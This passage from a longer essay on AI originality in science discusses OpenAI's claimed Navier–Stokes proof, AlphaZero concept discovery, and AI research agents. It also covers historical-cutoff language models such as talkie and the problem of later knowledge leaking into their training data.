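Outsiders had little information at first. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the company's press call with the machine-checkable proofs that rival mathematicians had already published. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to read. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any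 human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof might help the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it "doesn't teach us much". A Lean check doesn't make the proof easier to understand, because it confirms that each step follows from earlier ones without showing which few steps matter. People also have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the Navier–Stokes problem.

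Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations should yield new tools for understanding complicated flows, and perhaps better models of turbulence. The proof hasn't yet supplied such tools, so it resembles Appel and Haken's more than Galois's, but that could change. The French Academy of Sciences rejected Galois's own paper in 1831 because its referees couldn't follow it, even though it already contained the new concept. OpenAI's proof will turn out to be deep if mathematicians who rewrite the manuscript find an idea they can use elsewhere. If they find instead that the agents combined known techniques with great persistence, it will still be an extraordinary solution to a stated problem.

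People had also done preparatory work on the problem. Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next of the Clay Institute's problems to be solved. OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern the Euler equations with an added force. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians were also sharing rumours about the origin of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations. The credit is also unclear, because the summary of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits mathematicians at OpenAI, whereas the company credits an internal system.

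On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and the company warns that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts include a proof for one class of cases of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems. Mathematicians will need a long time to review so many papers, and longer to decide which of them contain a new idea. Readers can infer little about the model's reliability from the total unless OpenAI also says how many problems the model attempted.

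### Concepts from AlphaZero

Chess provides better evidence of new concepts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned the game by playing against itself, so any concepts it has didn't come from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that strong players lack and then teach those concepts to them.

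They looked for directions in the network's internal activity. In a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Call the network's activity along the preferred line z⁺ and its activity along a rejected line z⁻. The researchers looked for the simplest set of weights v for which

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

in as many such pairs as possible. In a toy network with three units, the activity might be (2, 5, 1) along the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) along the rejected one. Weights of (0, 1, 0) separate them, with 5 against 1, so the second unit seems to respond to whatever makes the preferred line better.

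A direction like this could be meaningless, or just a familiar idea such as keeping the king safe. So Schut's team showed examples of each concept to a weaker version of the network, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often on new examples. They also compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

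Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these puzzles, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. With so few players, practice at this kind of puzzle may account for some of the improvement. But players this strong had little ordinary chess knowledge left to learn in an afternoon.

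The study is good evidence that a machine can form a useful concept that nobody gave it, and that people can then learn it. But AlphaZero didn't name or explain its concepts, so a team of researchers had to extract them. The rules of chess also gave it a way to test which ideas worked. The result counts against Lovelace's objection more than against the ceiling claim, because AlphaZero didn't depend on human examples. The evidence is weaker for models that do. One small example is the shorthand that Astra invented to describe the games in ARC-AGI-3, but people had designed those games.

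### Choosing the question

People chose the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI's agents. The Clay Institute had stated it 26 years earlier, and people at OpenAI decided when to work on it. People also chose the problem in most other recent cases, and that choice is often hard to separate from the rest of the work. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, it contributed an important part of the discovery by deciding that the system was worth four years of study.

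Agents also have trouble with open-ended questions that people choose for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. Still, the results fit the pattern in mathematics, where agents do best when the problem itself defines success.

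*InquiTree* (2026) looks for the same weakness with tests built from 30 scientific papers, some published before each model's training data ended and some after. The agents did worse on the later papers, and *InquiTree* concludes that they are good at retrieving and combining knowledge but can't yet advance science independently. The comparison is suggestive, but a model may do better on an older paper because it remembers the results. The gap could therefore show how much memory helped with the older papers, rather than that newer ones need a special kind of originality. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, which is far behind current ones.

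The computer scientist Panchekha argues in *Can LLMs accelerate science?* that no prompt scientists could have written at the time would have led a model to the greatest discoveries, such as evolution or special relativity. Much of Einstein's achievement was asking what a moving observer would measure, so someone who knew to ask a model that question would already have made part of the discovery.

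### Models from the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing originality by training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Felin and Holweg imagined a language model from 1633 and predicted that it would dismiss Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the sun. Researchers have now built such models, including Ranke-4B, a family from the University of Zurich with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In his essay for Chatterji and colleagues, Felin says that Ranke-4B can't reason about new problems and only repeats the dominant beliefs of its time, but he reports no tests of it.

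The best-documented example is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its forecasts are poor. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, it predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, but many intelligent people in 1930 would have made the same predictions.

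Its makers also tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. After seeing some examples, it occasionally wrote a correct program, but only a single line or a slightly changed version of an example. In one case, it was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. This is a very small achievement, but the training text was meant to come entirely from before digital computers or modern programming languages existed. Levine and colleagues take it as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, and they found that performance improved slowly as models got larger.

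Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, comes closer to Hassabis's test. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes its model, which has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens. A later version, *GPT-1905*, has a cutoff just before Einstein's papers on special relativity and the photon. It would make an interesting test of explanation, because by 1904 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already published the equations at the centre of special relativity:

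x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

The Lorentz transformations convert the position and time of an event into those measured by an observer moving at constant speed. Lorentz regarded the transformed time as a mathematical aid. Einstein realised that it is the time the moving observer's clock shows, so two people can correctly disagree about whether two events happened at once. A model could produce the right equations by copying Lorentz, and a test that checked only the equations would credit it with Einstein's idea.

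The other danger is that later knowledge leaks into the training text, through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. An early version of talkie gave answers that reflected knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger version's answers include some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, but treat a second world war as unlikely. A leak may not affect every answer, so asking a model a few questions won't rule one out. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model in Hla's project was also trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained another without it.

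Researchers check whether later text has leaked into a model's training data by measuring how much descriptions of later events surprise the model. Surprise here is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, expressed in bits per byte of text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports it for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For models with a historical cutoff, surprise begins to rise around the cutoff date and is higher afterwards, as expected if their training data doesn't cover the later events. But the rise doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of models for classical Chinese, the measure of the rise was 1.09 both for a model of older text and for a model whose training collection contained the work used as the test.

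*SciTBERT* (2026) shows how far a careful team has to go to keep later knowledge out of a model. It is a series of models of scientific text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. The researchers trained each model from scratch on papers, patents and web pages up to that year, and gave each its own vocabulary. A single vocabulary from 2025 could have included one token for "COVID", and the 2015 model would then have contained a clue that this string of letters would become important.

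Knowledge can also leak into a model after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during training, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists after this training. Hla's models go through a final stage of reinforcement learning for discovery. Whoever designs the reward for such a stage knows what Planck and Einstein found, and could easily end up rewarding steps toward those findings.

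So far, a failure by one of these models wouldn't show much either. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the two versions of talkie scored 20.3% and 22.6%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2% and Kimi K3 94.4%. Hla's 1905 model learned from about 40 billion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned from 900 times as many. A model that knows so little physics wouldn't discover relativity, so its failure couldn't be blamed on the period its training text came from. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was far less capable than Astra.

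An unsolved problem avoids most of this, because nobody has written down a solution that could leak from published work. But the solution can still leak from people who are close to finding it, so the rumours about the Navier–Stokes proof affect more than who gets the credit.
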